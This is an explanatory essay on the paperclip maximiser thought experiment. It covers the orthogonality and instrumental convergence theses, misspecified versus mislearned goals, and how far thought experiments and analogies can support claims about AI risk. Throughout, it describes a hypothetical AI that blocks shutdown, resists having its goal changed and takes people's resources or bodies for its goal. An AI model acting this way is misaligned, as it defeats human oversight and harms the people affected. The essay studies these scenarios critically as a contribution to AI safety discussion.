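# Thought experiments and analogies for agents that pursue arbitrary goals

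## What is the paperclip maximiser meant to show?

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence (AI). In it, a very capable machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips turns the Earth and everyone on it into paperclips and the factories that make them. Philosophers and AI researchers have used the story since 2003 to explain that a highly capable agent can have almost any goal, and that agents with different goals tend to take some of the same steps. Other writers explain these ideas with genies, evolution, corporations, games and small computer simulations.

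### Agents, goals and expected utility

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions according to how well it expects them to serve a goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with a final goal. For example, most people want a bus ticket only to get somewhere.

Paperclips are the paperclip maximiser's final goal, whereas for people they are a means of holding papers together. This difference is easy to forget. Keith Henson, in a message that Yudkowsky (2004) answered on the SL4 mailing list, supposed that such a machine might start to think about what paperclips are for, move on to report covers because they do the job better, and end up making magnetic media. A person who wanted tidy papers might well do that, but an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has no reason to, because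 a report cover is not a paperclip.

Actions rarely have certain results, so an agent also needs a way to compare gambles. The usual measure is expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's value to the agent multiplied by its probability. In *Paperclip maximizer*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who has done most to spread the paperclip example, describes an expected paperclip maximiser with a very simple scale of value. It adds up how long each paperclip lasts and always prefers the action that it expects to yield the highest total, though it may be wrong about which action that is.

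Suppose, leaving aside how long the paperclips last, that the machine has two options:

- Start production at once, which is certain to yield 1,000,000 paperclips.
- Build a second machine first. This has a 60% chance of working, for a total of 3,000,000 paperclips, and a 40% chance of failing, which leaves time for only 500,000.

The first option is worth 1,000,000. The second is worth 0.6 × 3,000,000 + 0.4 × 500,000 = 2,000,000, so the agent builds the second machine. It doesn't value machines for their own sake, so the second machine is an instrumental goal.

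Now suppose that the only good site for the second machine has a village on it. The agent's calculation gives the same result, because the villagers affect it only if they can change the number of paperclips, by helping or by getting in the way. A human factory manager would presumably count destroying the village as a serious harm, but this agent gives that harm no weight because it values only paperclips.

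### The story and its disputed origin

The best-known early version is in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. The paper is about superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The story takes up two short passages. The first is in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from earlier technology. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence might want only to serve humanity, but it might equally have a sole goal that is "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he imagined how this might happen. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the resulting machine transforms "first all of earth and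 then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories.

Bostrom's 2003 description leaves out steps that he explained in later interviews. In Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), he said that the machine would make sure humans could not switch it off, because being switched off would mean fewer paperclips, and that it might get rid of humans early to prevent this. It would also try to get as many resources as possible, and human bodies contain atoms it could use.

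It is not clear who thought of the example first. The earliest known public mention is in a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. He mentioned "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips" in passing, with no sign that he was introducing something new. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that opened on 28 July that year, but people write conference papers months before they present them, so he may have thought of the example before Yudkowsky's message.

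Yudkowsky has been fairly relaxed about who gets credit for the idea. *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018), a transcript from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, records the podcaster Sam Harris asking him whether the idea was Bostrom's. He replied, "As far as I know, it's me", then said it could still be Bostrom. In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message that he remembered writing, and nobody seems to have produced it. The wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, has at different times credited Bostrom, conversations between the two men, and Yudkowsky's mailing-list post. The two knew each other's work (Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky twice, though not for paperclips), and they may have discussed the idea or chosen paperclips independently. The origin matters mainly because they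 went on to draw different lessons from the story.

### Why the goal is a dull one

The thought experiment works with almost any goal. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a program taking over the Earth's resources to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture. LessWrong's current wiki entry, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, explains that paperclips were chosen because anyone is unlikely to build such a machine, and because the goal seems to pose little danger and stirs little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

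Making paperclips is not a violent goal, so any harm the paperclip maximiser does must come from the way a very capable agent pursues a goal that leaves people out. If the machine were instead built to win wars and killed a great many people, readers would attribute the deaths to its violent goal.

The paperclip maximiser also needs no malice to be dangerous. In *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), Bostrom said the worry is that a machine would work with great skill towards "an objective that differs from what we really want", not that it would hate or resent its makers. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) reports that he devised the story to expose the habit of picturing superintelligent machines as clever people. Someone who pictures them that way looks for a motive, such as revenge or ambition, and feels safer if they find none.

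Yudkowsky wanted the goal to be worthless as well as harmless-looking. By his account in the MIRI transcript, he was answering people who felt that humans should not constrain minds smarter than their own, because whatever those minds created would be worthwhile. If he had described some strange alien art, his opponents could have replied that humans might come to appreciate it, whereas paperclips would still seem pointless however long people thought about them.

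The dullness of the goal can make the story seem silly. The journalist who interviewed Bostrom for Salon thought that paperclip doom sounded "kind of dumb" for a superintelligence, and asked why such a machine would not understand what its makers had meant. Yudkowsky had already given a short reply in a message of March 2003, where he said that the goal looks stupid only to someone who judges it by the whole of human morality. Whether that reply works depends on what "intelligence" means, a question Bostrom took up nine years after his first paper.

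### The two theses

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, expressed the ideas behind the story as two general claims. The first, which he called the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes are at right angles, so on a graph of intelligence against goals, a point can move along one axis without moving along the other. By intelligence, Bostrom meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, not wisdom or sensitivity to moral reasons.

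Bostrom allowed for exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote that retellings tend to omit, he added that the thesis is only that nearly every combination of intelligence and goal is logically possible, not that any particular one would be easy to build. He did think that simple goals, such as calculating the digits of pi, would probably be technically easier to build in than human values, but the thesis does not depend on this.

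The instrumental convergence thesis is about what agents do once they have a goal. Certain instrumental goals, Bostrom argued, raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. This is a tendency claim, a claim about what happens in most cases of some kind. He listed five such goals:

- staying in existence
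- keeping one's present final goals
- improving one's own reasoning and knowledge
- developing better technology
- acquiring resources

The paperclip story opens with a superintelligence that wants only paperclips, which illustrates the orthogonality thesis. Nearly everything after that illustrates instrumental convergence. The machine prevents people from switching it off because it can make more paperclips if it is still running. It resists a change of goal because a future self that wanted something else would make fewer. It spreads into space and takes people apart to get materials. Yudkowsky used the example to illustrate convergence in a short list of claims that he put to the economist Bryan Caplan. As Caplan (2016) quotes him, a paperclip maximiser does not hate you, but you are made of atoms that it could use, so it gives up something by leaving you alive. Bostrom extended the point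 to an agent that wants just 32 paperclips. If it gives up nothing by acquiring extra resources and has nothing better to do, it could go on acquiring them to check repeatedly that it had made 32.

The paperclip story needs both the orthogonality and convergence theses. If only orthogonality held, a brilliant machine could have a pointless goal, but it might pursue that goal without bothering anyone. If only convergence held, powerful agents would gather resources and protect themselves, but they might all be wise and kind and use the resources well. Bostrom's conclusion separates the theses in much the same way. He uses orthogonality to reject the assumption that a superintelligence must share the values people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence or scientific curiosity, and convergence to reject the assumption that a machine with a harmless-sounding goal would leave people alone.

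The argument that agents will keep their goals also gives reason for hope, as Bostrom stressed in 2003. If an agent judges every change to itself by its present goals, a superintelligence that starts out friendly has good reason to stay friendly. On this view a great deal depends on which goal the machine starts with, and the story has two quite different accounts of how it could start with the wrong one.

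### A careless order or a failed lesson

In the version most people know, the owner of a paperclip factory tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it does. The owner meant something like "as many as we can sell, without breaking the law or hurting anyone", but left most of that out. This is a misspecified goal, meaning one that the designers wrote down or rewarded but did not intend. Bostrom's 2003 paper has no factory, though he later told a version with one. In the paper, programmers make a big mistake in the goal system. That fits the same pattern, because he recommended giving a superintelligence an explicit top goal, which somebody would have to write. Recent retellings mostly treat the story as a warning about misspecified goals. Arun's *Let's make paperclips!* calls it a thought experiment about poorly specified AI. In TDWI's *The Thought Experiment Behind AI Alignment*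 (2026), paperclips stand for any objective that sounds reasonable but does not fully capture what the designers wanted.

Yudkowsky regards the factory story as a distortion. He said in the MIRI transcript that the people who build advanced AI are "not dumb enough" to tell it to make paperclips. He worried that they would aim at something sensible and miss, because it is technically hard to get an AI to have a particular goal, keep it and act on it. The machine would end up with a more or less random goal, and the thing that best satisfied it might be a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip. Such a goal is mislearned, meaning that the agent acquires it in training but it differs from the goal the agent was trained on. Specialists call a mislearned goal an inner alignment failure and a misspecified goal an outer alignment failure. The LessWrong entry now has the machine make "squiggles"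 instead of paperclips, so that readers don't picture a factory.

Yudkowsky may remember correctly that he meant this from the start, but the surviving record does not settle it. His message of March 2003 mentions only a machine devoted to paperclips, not training or molecules. His fuller account came years later, and he offered money for the earlier message that might confirm it.

The difference matters because the two failures call for different remedies. If a goal is misspecified, the designers can add the missing conditions, test the wording against odd cases, or avoid relying on exact wording. Bostrom suggested the last of these in 2003, proposing that the superintelligence work out what people intend by a request so that a clumsy phrase does less damage.

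That suggestion assumes that the machine already wants to do what people intend. A machine that has learned the wrong goal may understand perfectly what its makers want and still make squiggles, because understanding what they want does not make it want the same thing. This also answers the Salon journalist's question. Rewriting the instruction will not help, because the instruction was not the problem. The designers would need training methods that reliably produce the goal they intend, and a way to find out which goal a system has acquired. Good behaviour in training is weak evidence of the intended goal, because two different goals can lead to the same actions throughout training. Specifying a good goal and instilling it are also separate problems, so a laboratory that could instil any goal exactly as written could still write down a bad one.

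### An illustration, not a forecast

Bostrom presented the paperclip maximiser as a possibility, not a prediction. He introduced the 2003 paper as "a cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas", and its paperclip passages describe only what is possible or "could result". The NZ Herald likewise wrote that he was not saying his scenarios in general will happen. He said in the Salon interview that the goal could be anything, so it is no objection that nobody would ever build a paperclip maximiser. He chose paperclips partly for that reason. The thought experiment later inspired a popular computer game, *Universal Paperclips*.

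Yudkowsky also uses paperclips as a stand-in, but he makes a bolder claim. He told Harris that the question is "what's actually going to happen", and answered that the first very powerful AI systems may well end up with goals that nobody chose. Supporting that claim requires evidence about how real systems acquire their goals.

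## What can a thought experiment or an analogy prove?

Bostrom held that a paperclip maximiser could exist. Yudkowsky wanted to show which goals real AI systems will end up with, which is much harder. A story that is good enough to show that such a maximiser is possible may be almost no help in predicting the goals of real systems.

### Possible, typical or likely

Claims about paperclip maximisers come in three strengths:

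- A possibility claim is that something could exist or happen. For example, a very capable agent could have paperclips as its only final goal.
- A tendency claim is that something happens in most cases of a stated kind, or happens unless someone prevents it. For example, most very capable agents that want only paperclips would try to stop people from switching them off.
- A forecast is a claim about how likely something is in the actual future. For example, there is at least a 5% chance that a machine with some equally pointless goal will control the world by 2100.

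One consistent case is enough to support a possibility claim, and a single possible case can refute a claim about what must always be so. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier described people who had justified true beliefs that did not seem to amount to knowledge, and so persuaded most philosophers that knowledge is not simply justified true belief. It didn't matter whether anyone had ever been in those situations. In the same way, if a paperclip maximiser is possible, then it is false that any sufficiently intelligent being must be benevolent.

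A tendency claim needs more support, because one case cannot show what most cases are like. Someone has to explain what produces the behaviour and show that the explanation covers a wide range of agents. A forecast also needs facts about the world, such as which systems companies will build, what goals training will give those systems, and how often people will catch mistakes in time.

Adding detail to a story makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. Suppose the paperclip story requires four things to go wrong, and each has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all four is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. To estimate the chance of any similar disaster, a forecaster would have to add the chances of the other ways it could happen, so the final figure could be higher or lower than a reader of the story would guess.

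### How a story can teach without new data

People seem to learn from thought experiments, even though they observe nothing new during them. In *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, the philosopher of science John Norton explains this by treating thought experiments as ordinary arguments in the form of a picture or a story. They start from what people already know or assume and draw out what follows. If a premise is false or a step is faulty, the thought experiment fails, as any other argument would.

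Norton supports this view with pairs of thought experiments that contradict each other. In one experiment, a helicopter rotor pushes a mass *m* of air downwards every second at speed *v*, which gives a lift of *mv*. If you double the rotor's radius, it sweeps four times the area. If you also halve its rate of rotation, and the speed of the air falls in proportion, the rotor moves 2*m* of air per second at speed *v*/2, and the lift is still *mv*. If you repeat this forever, you get an infinitely large rotor that stands still and holds up the helicopter. The contradicting experiment starts with a rotor that isn't turning, which gives no lift. If you keep doubling its size, you get an infinitely large, motionless rotor that still gives no lift.

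At least one of these arguments must contain a mistake. Both rely on a step from what is true of every finite rotor to what is true of an infinite one, so that step is a sensible place to look for it. The paperclip story also extends something familiar, skill at getting what one wants, to an extreme.

On Norton's view, the way to judge the paperclip story is to write it out as an argument:

1. The machine always does whatever it expects to yield the most paperclips.
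2. People would switch the machine off if they could, and they and their belongings contain material it could use.
3. The machine can stop them and take the material, and it would gain more paperclips by doing so than it would lose.
4. Therefore, it stops them and takes the material.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 1 is part of the description of the machine, and premise 2 is hard to deny. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, and the story gives no reason to believe that this premise will be true of any real machine. In a rival story, the machine could face opponents strong enough to make fighting a worse option than trade, and people might then survive. Premise 3 would be true in one story and false in the other, and telling either of them more vividly would not show which is right.

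James Robert Brown's *Why Thought Experiments Transcend Empiricism* defends a stronger view, that some thought experiments give knowledge that does not depend on observation. According to Norton, Brown thinks the laws of nature exist in an abstract realm and the right thought experiment lets us grasp them directly. Norton replies that people know a good deal about when eyesight fails, such as in dim light or at a distance, but nobody can tell when this kind of grasping has failed. Even if Brown is right, his view would help little with forecasts about AI, because the goals of the machines that companies happen to build are not laws of nature.

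Thomas Kuhn and Tamar Gendler suggested that thought experiments can expose faults in people's concepts. Galileo, for example, asked what would happen if someone tied a light weight to a heavy one. If heavier things fall faster, the light weight should slow the heavy one down, but the pair should also fall faster than the heavy one alone, because it weighs more. The contradiction disappears if all bodies fall alike. Norton agrees that thought experiments can change concepts, but points out that plain arguments can too. The paperclip maximiser is a fairly good example of a thought experiment that exposes a fault in a concept. Everyday talk of intelligence tends to mix skill at reaching goals with good sense about which goals to have, and the story describes an agent that has the first without the second.

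*Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026) adopts Norton's view and distinguishes thought experiments from speculative fiction about the future. A thought experiment uses a scenario that isolates the features that matter, whether or not it is likely to happen. The paper judges thought experiments partly by their validity, meaning whether the conclusion follows, and their soundness, which also requires true premises. The paperclip argument above is valid, but its soundness depends on whether its premises are true of the machine.

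The philosopher Daniel Dennett called thought experiments like these "intuition pumps" because they are designed to produce a strong reaction in the reader. He invented many himself and didn't mean the term purely as a criticism, but he thought readers should check what was causing their reaction. He advised them to "turn all the knobs", an idea he credited to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, which means changing the details one at a time to see whether the reaction persists.

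If the machine's goal is to cure cancer by any means instead of to make paperclips, it still has a reason to take people's atoms, so the danger doesn't depend on the goal being silly. If the machine is only as capable as an ordinary factory manager, the police can stop it. If it has a thousand equally capable rivals with other goals, it is hard to know what happens. Much of the reaction to the thought experiment therefore seems to come from the machine's overwhelming power, which is premise 3.

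### When a comparison supports a conclusion

An argument by analogy starts with a familiar case, the source, and an unfamiliar one, the target, that are alike in some known ways. It concludes that the target may also have some further feature of the source. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives the example of an argument Thomas Reid made in 1785. Like the Earth, the other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes, and several have moons, so Reid thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that living things might inhabit them.

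The economist John Maynard Keynes named the parts of an argument by analogy in 1921, and the philosopher Mary Hesse built on his terms in the 1960s. The positive analogy is the set of known similarities, such as orbiting the sun, and the negative analogy is the set of known differences. The neutral analogy is everything about the source that might or might not be true of the target, including the argument's conclusion. When the target is a future technology, much of the analogy is bound to be neutral.

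Counting similarities doesn't work as a way to judge an analogy, because some similarities make the conclusion less likely. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that Mars might support simple life. Mars is colder now than it was in ancient times, which makes it more like Antarctica. But cold makes it harder for life to survive, so this extra similarity makes life on present-day Mars less likely.

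Hesse concluded that the similarities between an analogy's source and target must be causally connected to the conclusion. She also held that an analogy fails if the target lacks something essential to how the source works. Physicists once modelled heat as a fluid, and the model was fruitful for a time. Then they discovered that heat is not conserved. Conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow, so the analogy failed by Hesse's standard.

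Bartha thinks Hesse's rules are too strict, partly because they exclude mathematics, which has no causal relations. He replaces them with two conditions. The source must have a clear connection between the known similarities and the further feature, and there must be reason to think the same connection could exist in the target. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter, so someone might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area. Bartha would identify the assumptions used in the proof for rectangles and check whether any of them is known to fail in three dimensions.

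Even a good analogy usually shows only that an idea is worth investigating. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its smell. Because of these similarities, he thought that pointed metal, which attracted the fluid, would probably attract lightning too. He still called for a test, writing, "Let the experiment be made."

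### Barnett's case against AI risk analogies

In 2024 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett complained that people who worry about AI use analogies as though they were evidence. His examples included comparisons of AI to a superior alien species, nuclear weapons and an engineered virus. He thought such comparisons establish almost nothing about how real AI systems work, but leave the audience feeling that they have a model of one.

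Barnett distinguished three uses of analogies. The first is to explain a new idea, and the second is to give someone a mental picture. He had no objection to either as long as nobody mistook it for an argument. The third is to supply one member of a reference class, a set of similar cases used to estimate how often something happens. Barnett thought this was weak evidence unless someone collected all the relevant cases, including those that pointed the other way.

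Barnett mainly objected that people choose their analogies selectively. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, had said in a podcast interview that training an AI might be like raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but could tear your face off as an adult, however well you raise it. Barnett asked why she had chosen a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. He accepted that the chimpanzee analogy shows that an AI could turn out badly despite good treatment, but saw no reason to prefer it as a guide to what is likely. He made the same complaint about comparing AI training to human evolution, since it could also be compared to learning within a single lifetime.

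Barnett wanted people to argue directly from facts about AI systems. To show how his expectations differed from the usual picture, he described AIs that people train on human data, shape deliberately and bring into society to fill roles designed for humans. He expected progress to be gradual and oversight to increase. He called this a simple extension of existing trends.

Critics replied that the extension was itself full of comparisons. AIs that enter society, learn its language and grow up among people sound a lot like children, and readers who have that image in mind will find the outcome reassuring. Barnett answered that he had labelled the passage as a picture and not an argument. But the criticism also applies to extrapolation. Extending a trend means assuming that the future will resemble the past in the relevant way, and nobody can check that assumption directly for systems that don't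 exist yet. One critic added that readers can at least see the assumptions in an open analogy, but may mistake a hidden one for technical reasoning.

Others defended Cotra's chimpanzee comparison on narrower grounds, as a useful answer to people who think of AI as a child who will turn out well if its parents are kind. Her interviewer had also brought up the opposite picture, of AI as a tool like Google Maps. She had explained that she thought this was wrong because engineers design a map application piece by piece, but do not design a trained AI that way. One commenter suggested making this a habit, so that whoever offers an analogy also offers a plausible rival and explains why the first is better, or where between the two AI is likely to fall.

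Probably no one could follow Barnett's advice completely, and he didn't ask for a total ban on analogies. But his preference for direct arguments is sound where a direct argument exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who already knows a general rule that covers the target can apply the rule and ignore the source. For instance, if we knew that training instils only shallow habits in any powerful system, we would not need the analogy with chimpanzees.

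Both optimists and pessimists about AI risk use analogies. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to pick out the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Yann LeCun, an optimist and a pioneer of modern AI, said that a personal AI assistant would block manipulative AIs the way a spam filter blocks spam. LeCun's analogy assumes that defences will keep up with attacks, which is a claim about cause and effect. Across the podcasts, 76% of conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise. The paper also found that guests who disagreed about existential risk differed mainly over causes and forecasts. A good analogy should help with those questions rather than assume the answers.

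### Does the paperclip story only reveal our fears?

Erik Larson argues in *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, October 2026) that thought experiments like Bostrom's reveal more about human intuitions and fears than about AI. *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026) makes a similar argument about stories in which AI develops a will to survive, seizes resources and manipulates people.

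Larson is right in one respect. If Norton's account is correct, a story from 2003 cannot contain new information about the AI systems of 2026, so anyone who wants to know how those systems behave has to study them.

It doesn't follow that the story is mainly about fear, because its claim about resources doesn't depend on the reader being frightened. We can test this if we change another detail of the story, as Dennett suggests, and remove the potential victims. On a lifeless planet, the paperclip maximiser would still dismantle mountains for their iron, because more iron means more paperclips. Bostrom had also removed the motives that usually make a villain frightening, such as hatred and revenge.

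Fear may have had more influence on premise 3. A single machine that overpowers everyone and takes everything looks rather like a human conqueror, and people may find it plausible because history and films have made conquerors familiar. If so, the remedy is to examine the premise, because an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Larson's essay includes a good example. At 16, Einstein imagined keeping pace with a ray of light and asked himself what he would see. This was an intuition, but it was also about light, and it eventually led him to special relativity.

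### A four-step comparison test

Norton, Hesse, Bartha and Barnett were working on different problems, but their advice combines into a short test for any comparison:

1. State the claim, and say whether it is a possibility claim, a tendency claim or a forecast.
2. List the features of the source that the claim depends on.
3. Check that the target has those features.
4. Look for a rival source that points the other way, and ask what explains the difference.

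In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, Mike Brock (2026) complains that guests on political podcasts invite listeners to imagine being an animal at the mercy of humans, but never explain which properties of the animal they are attributing to the software or how they know the software has them.

Cotra's chimpanzee is a good case for the test because people have used it to support claims of different strengths.

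The possibility claim is that an AI could behave well while it is weak and do serious harm once it is strong, even if its makers trained it carefully. The tendency claim is that this usually happens. A forecast would add a probability and a date.

One way to assess an analogy is to list its features. A chimpanzee grows stronger than the people who raised it. Its keepers can see what it does but not what it is disposed to do later. Most importantly, it inherits much of its nature from wild ancestors, and a kind upbringing does not remove that inheritance, so affection is not enough to make it safe.

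The analogy partly fits its target. AI systems do become more capable, and their makers often judge them by their behaviour. But developers can also copy a system, test it in thousands of situations and inspect its internal workings, although they understand those workings poorly. It is also doubtful whether AI systems have an inherited nature. A neural network has no wild ancestors, and it starts with random numbers that training then adjusts. Early training on huge amounts of text might create something like a nature that later training only covers up, or later training might change the system all the way through. The inherited nature is the analogy's most important feature, and in Hesse's terms it is part of the neutral analogy.

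One way to test an analogy between training an AI and raising a chimpanzee is to look for a rival analogy. People also raise golden retrievers, which could badly injure a child but very seldom do, because breeders spent many generations choosing dogs with gentle temperaments. A chimpanzee raised in a house is still a wild animal. Which analogy fits better depends on whether training an AI is more like raising an animal or breeding one. Training resembles breeding in that it changes the system itself and developers keep the versions that behave well. But breeders could watch adult dogs before choosing which to breed from, and the dogs never became more intelligent than the breeders.

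The comparison with dogs doesn't rule out the possibility claim. But the tendency claim is unsupported, because an equally natural source for the analogy suggests the opposite, and nobody has shown which source AI resembles. The comparison also raises a useful question for experiments, which is how deeply training changes a system's dispositions.

### Do vivid comparisons change minds?

A comparison has persuasive force if it changes what people believe, and evidential force if it gives them a good reason to change their beliefs. It can have one without the other. A dull but well-matched analogy may convince nobody, and the example of a chimpanzee tearing someone's face off is memorable regardless of what it proves.

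In the best-known experiments on this, from 2011, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. In one version, crime was described as a beast preying on the city, and in the other as a virus infecting it. Both versions gave the same crime figures. When asked what the city should do, over 70% of the people who had read about a beast suggested enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with about 55% of those who had read about a virus. When asked what had influenced them, most people pointed to the statistics and very few mentioned the metaphor.

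In 2014 Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers tried to repeat the result in four experiments with similar texts. They added a version with no metaphor, and in two of the experiments they also asked people for their views before they read anything. Reading about crime increased support for enforcement, but it made no difference whether the text described crime as a beast, a virus or neither. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with new experiments that found the effect again, and argued that public opinion about the possible responses to crime had shifted since their first study. A single metaphor may sometimes change people's answers, but the effect is too unreliable to assume that it carries over to AI.

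There is less direct evidence about AI. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, showed some of them a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It explains how a capable system with a badly chosen objective could cause harm, and ends by comparing this to the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas. In 2016, 39% of respondents thought the passage described a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and in 2022, 58% did. AI changed a great deal in those six years, which may explain the rise. AI Impacts did not test a version without the stories, so the survey can't show whether they made the passage more convincing.

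A small 2022 study suggests that experts may prefer plain arguments to analogies. Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate several introductions to AI risk. The researchers tended to prefer technical pieces by people in their own field. One of the pieces they liked least, by Cotra, compares humanity to an eight-year-old who inherits a large company and must choose an adult to run it. The pieces differed in many other ways, so the analogy may not explain its low rating.

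Nobody seems to have measured how the paperclip story itself affects people's beliefs. A good experiment would give one group the story, a second group the same premises in plain language, and a third group neither. Participants would then answer separate questions about whether such a machine is possible, whether most capable machines would behave that way, and how likely a disaster is. If the first group thought a disaster was more likely than the second group did, the difference would be due to the way the story was told, because both groups had the same premises.

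## Could a very intelligent agent want only paperclips?

The orthogonality thesis implies that a paperclip maximiser could exist, since it allows almost any level of intelligence to be combined with almost any final goal. But people use the thesis to argue for at least three different claims, some of which are much better supported than others.

Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that a highly intelligent mind that wants paperclips could exist. The strong thesis is that such a mind need not be more complicated, less efficient or more defective than other minds. The only extra difficulty it faces is any involved in working out how to make paperclips.

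The claim that real AI systems are likely to have arbitrary goals is separate from both theses, though people often introduce it without saying so. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* criticizes this "switcheroo", in which people argue for the theoretical possibility and then treat hostile AI as probable.

### Planning well for an odd goal

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at planning, so someone can have a very odd goal and still count as highly intelligent. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational, and Bostrom leaves that open. The man might still be a superb planner who, for example, schedules all his dental work for Tuesdays.

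A second argument comes from the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. People who believe it is raining take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact without coming to want anything new. Many philosophers think he was wrong, but Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could still be true. A strong enough desire for paperclips might outweigh any beliefs that motivate by themselves. A machine might also be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs, or have a mind so alien that it contains nothing like beliefs and desires.

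Yudkowsky argues by imagining that aliens offered humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble earning it. They would ask how many paperclips each plan would yield and look for a plan with a high number. They would also keep eating, and they would study electromagnetism if they thought it would lead to better factories. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has to answer the same questions, so it should be able to answer them just as well. The thesis doesn't cover goals that people couldn't achieve even for pay, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even.

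The argument from pay is persuasive that an intelligent agent could plan how to make paperclips. It is less clear whether such an agent could want only paperclips, because the people in the example have human minds, with curiosity, friendships and many other goals. Yudkowsky assumes that a designer could remove all that and keep the ability to plan.

### What someone who denies the thesis must believe

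The most detailed defence of the orthogonality thesis is Stuart Armstrong's *Arguing Orthogonality, published form* (2013). He admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. Like Bostrom, he makes an exception for an agent that wants to be stupid, and he adds one for an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is. He sets such goals aside and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

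Armstrong starts with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that works with any reward signal. No real computer could run AIXI, so he imagines giving an AIXI-like agent the job of designing a practical machine with some goal, G. Anyone who says that no efficient machine could have goal G must also say that this designer would fail, that a human society with a million years and huge resources would fail, and that no course of training or evolution could produce such a machine.

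Armstrong then notes that human goals vary enormously, and that people will do an even wider range of things for a salary or at gunpoint. He suggests building a machine that combines the roles of boss and employee, with a simple component that measures progress towards G and a capable component that works to achieve G.

Another of his arguments uses an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions. If someone could build one, they could connect it to an ordinary AI with goal G. That AI would ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then choose the one that best served G. The combined system would pursue G with superhuman skill. So anyone who denies the thesis for superintelligent machines must also deny that anyone could build an oracle.

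These arguments work best against the idea that all superintelligent machines would end up with one of a few goals. Armstrong concedes that they are weaker against the idea that such machines could not have certain goals, and that they do not prove the thesis for machines people could build.

### A chess program that plays to lose

A traditional chess program has an evaluation, which gives each position a score, and a search, which looks ahead for moves that lead to high scores. Suppose the score is the program's lead in material, counted in pawns, with a huge bonus for giving checkmate and a huge penalty for suffering it. The search assumes that the opponent always chooses the reply worst for the program.

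Now reverse the sign of every score and leave the search alone. If the program has two moves available and the opponent has two replies to each, the results might be as follows:

| Move | Scores after each reply | Worst case | Reversed scores | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2, +5 | +2 | −2, −5 | −5 |
| B | −4, +1 | −4 | +4, −1 | −1 |

The original program plays A, because +2 is better than −4. The reversed program plays B, because −1 is better than −5. On a faster computer, the reversed program would look further ahead, but it would still play to lose. Armstrong quotes an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

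Changing the sign reverses the program's goal, but it also reverses the counting of material, which was only a rule of thumb for winning. The reversed program therefore tries to give away pieces. Its search assumes that the opponent is also trying to lose, and giving away pieces is a bad idea against such an opponent, because a player needs powerful pieces to force an unwilling opponent to deliver checkmate. A careful programmer would keep the search, reverse only the scores for winning and losing, and replace the rules of thumb that don't suit the new goal.

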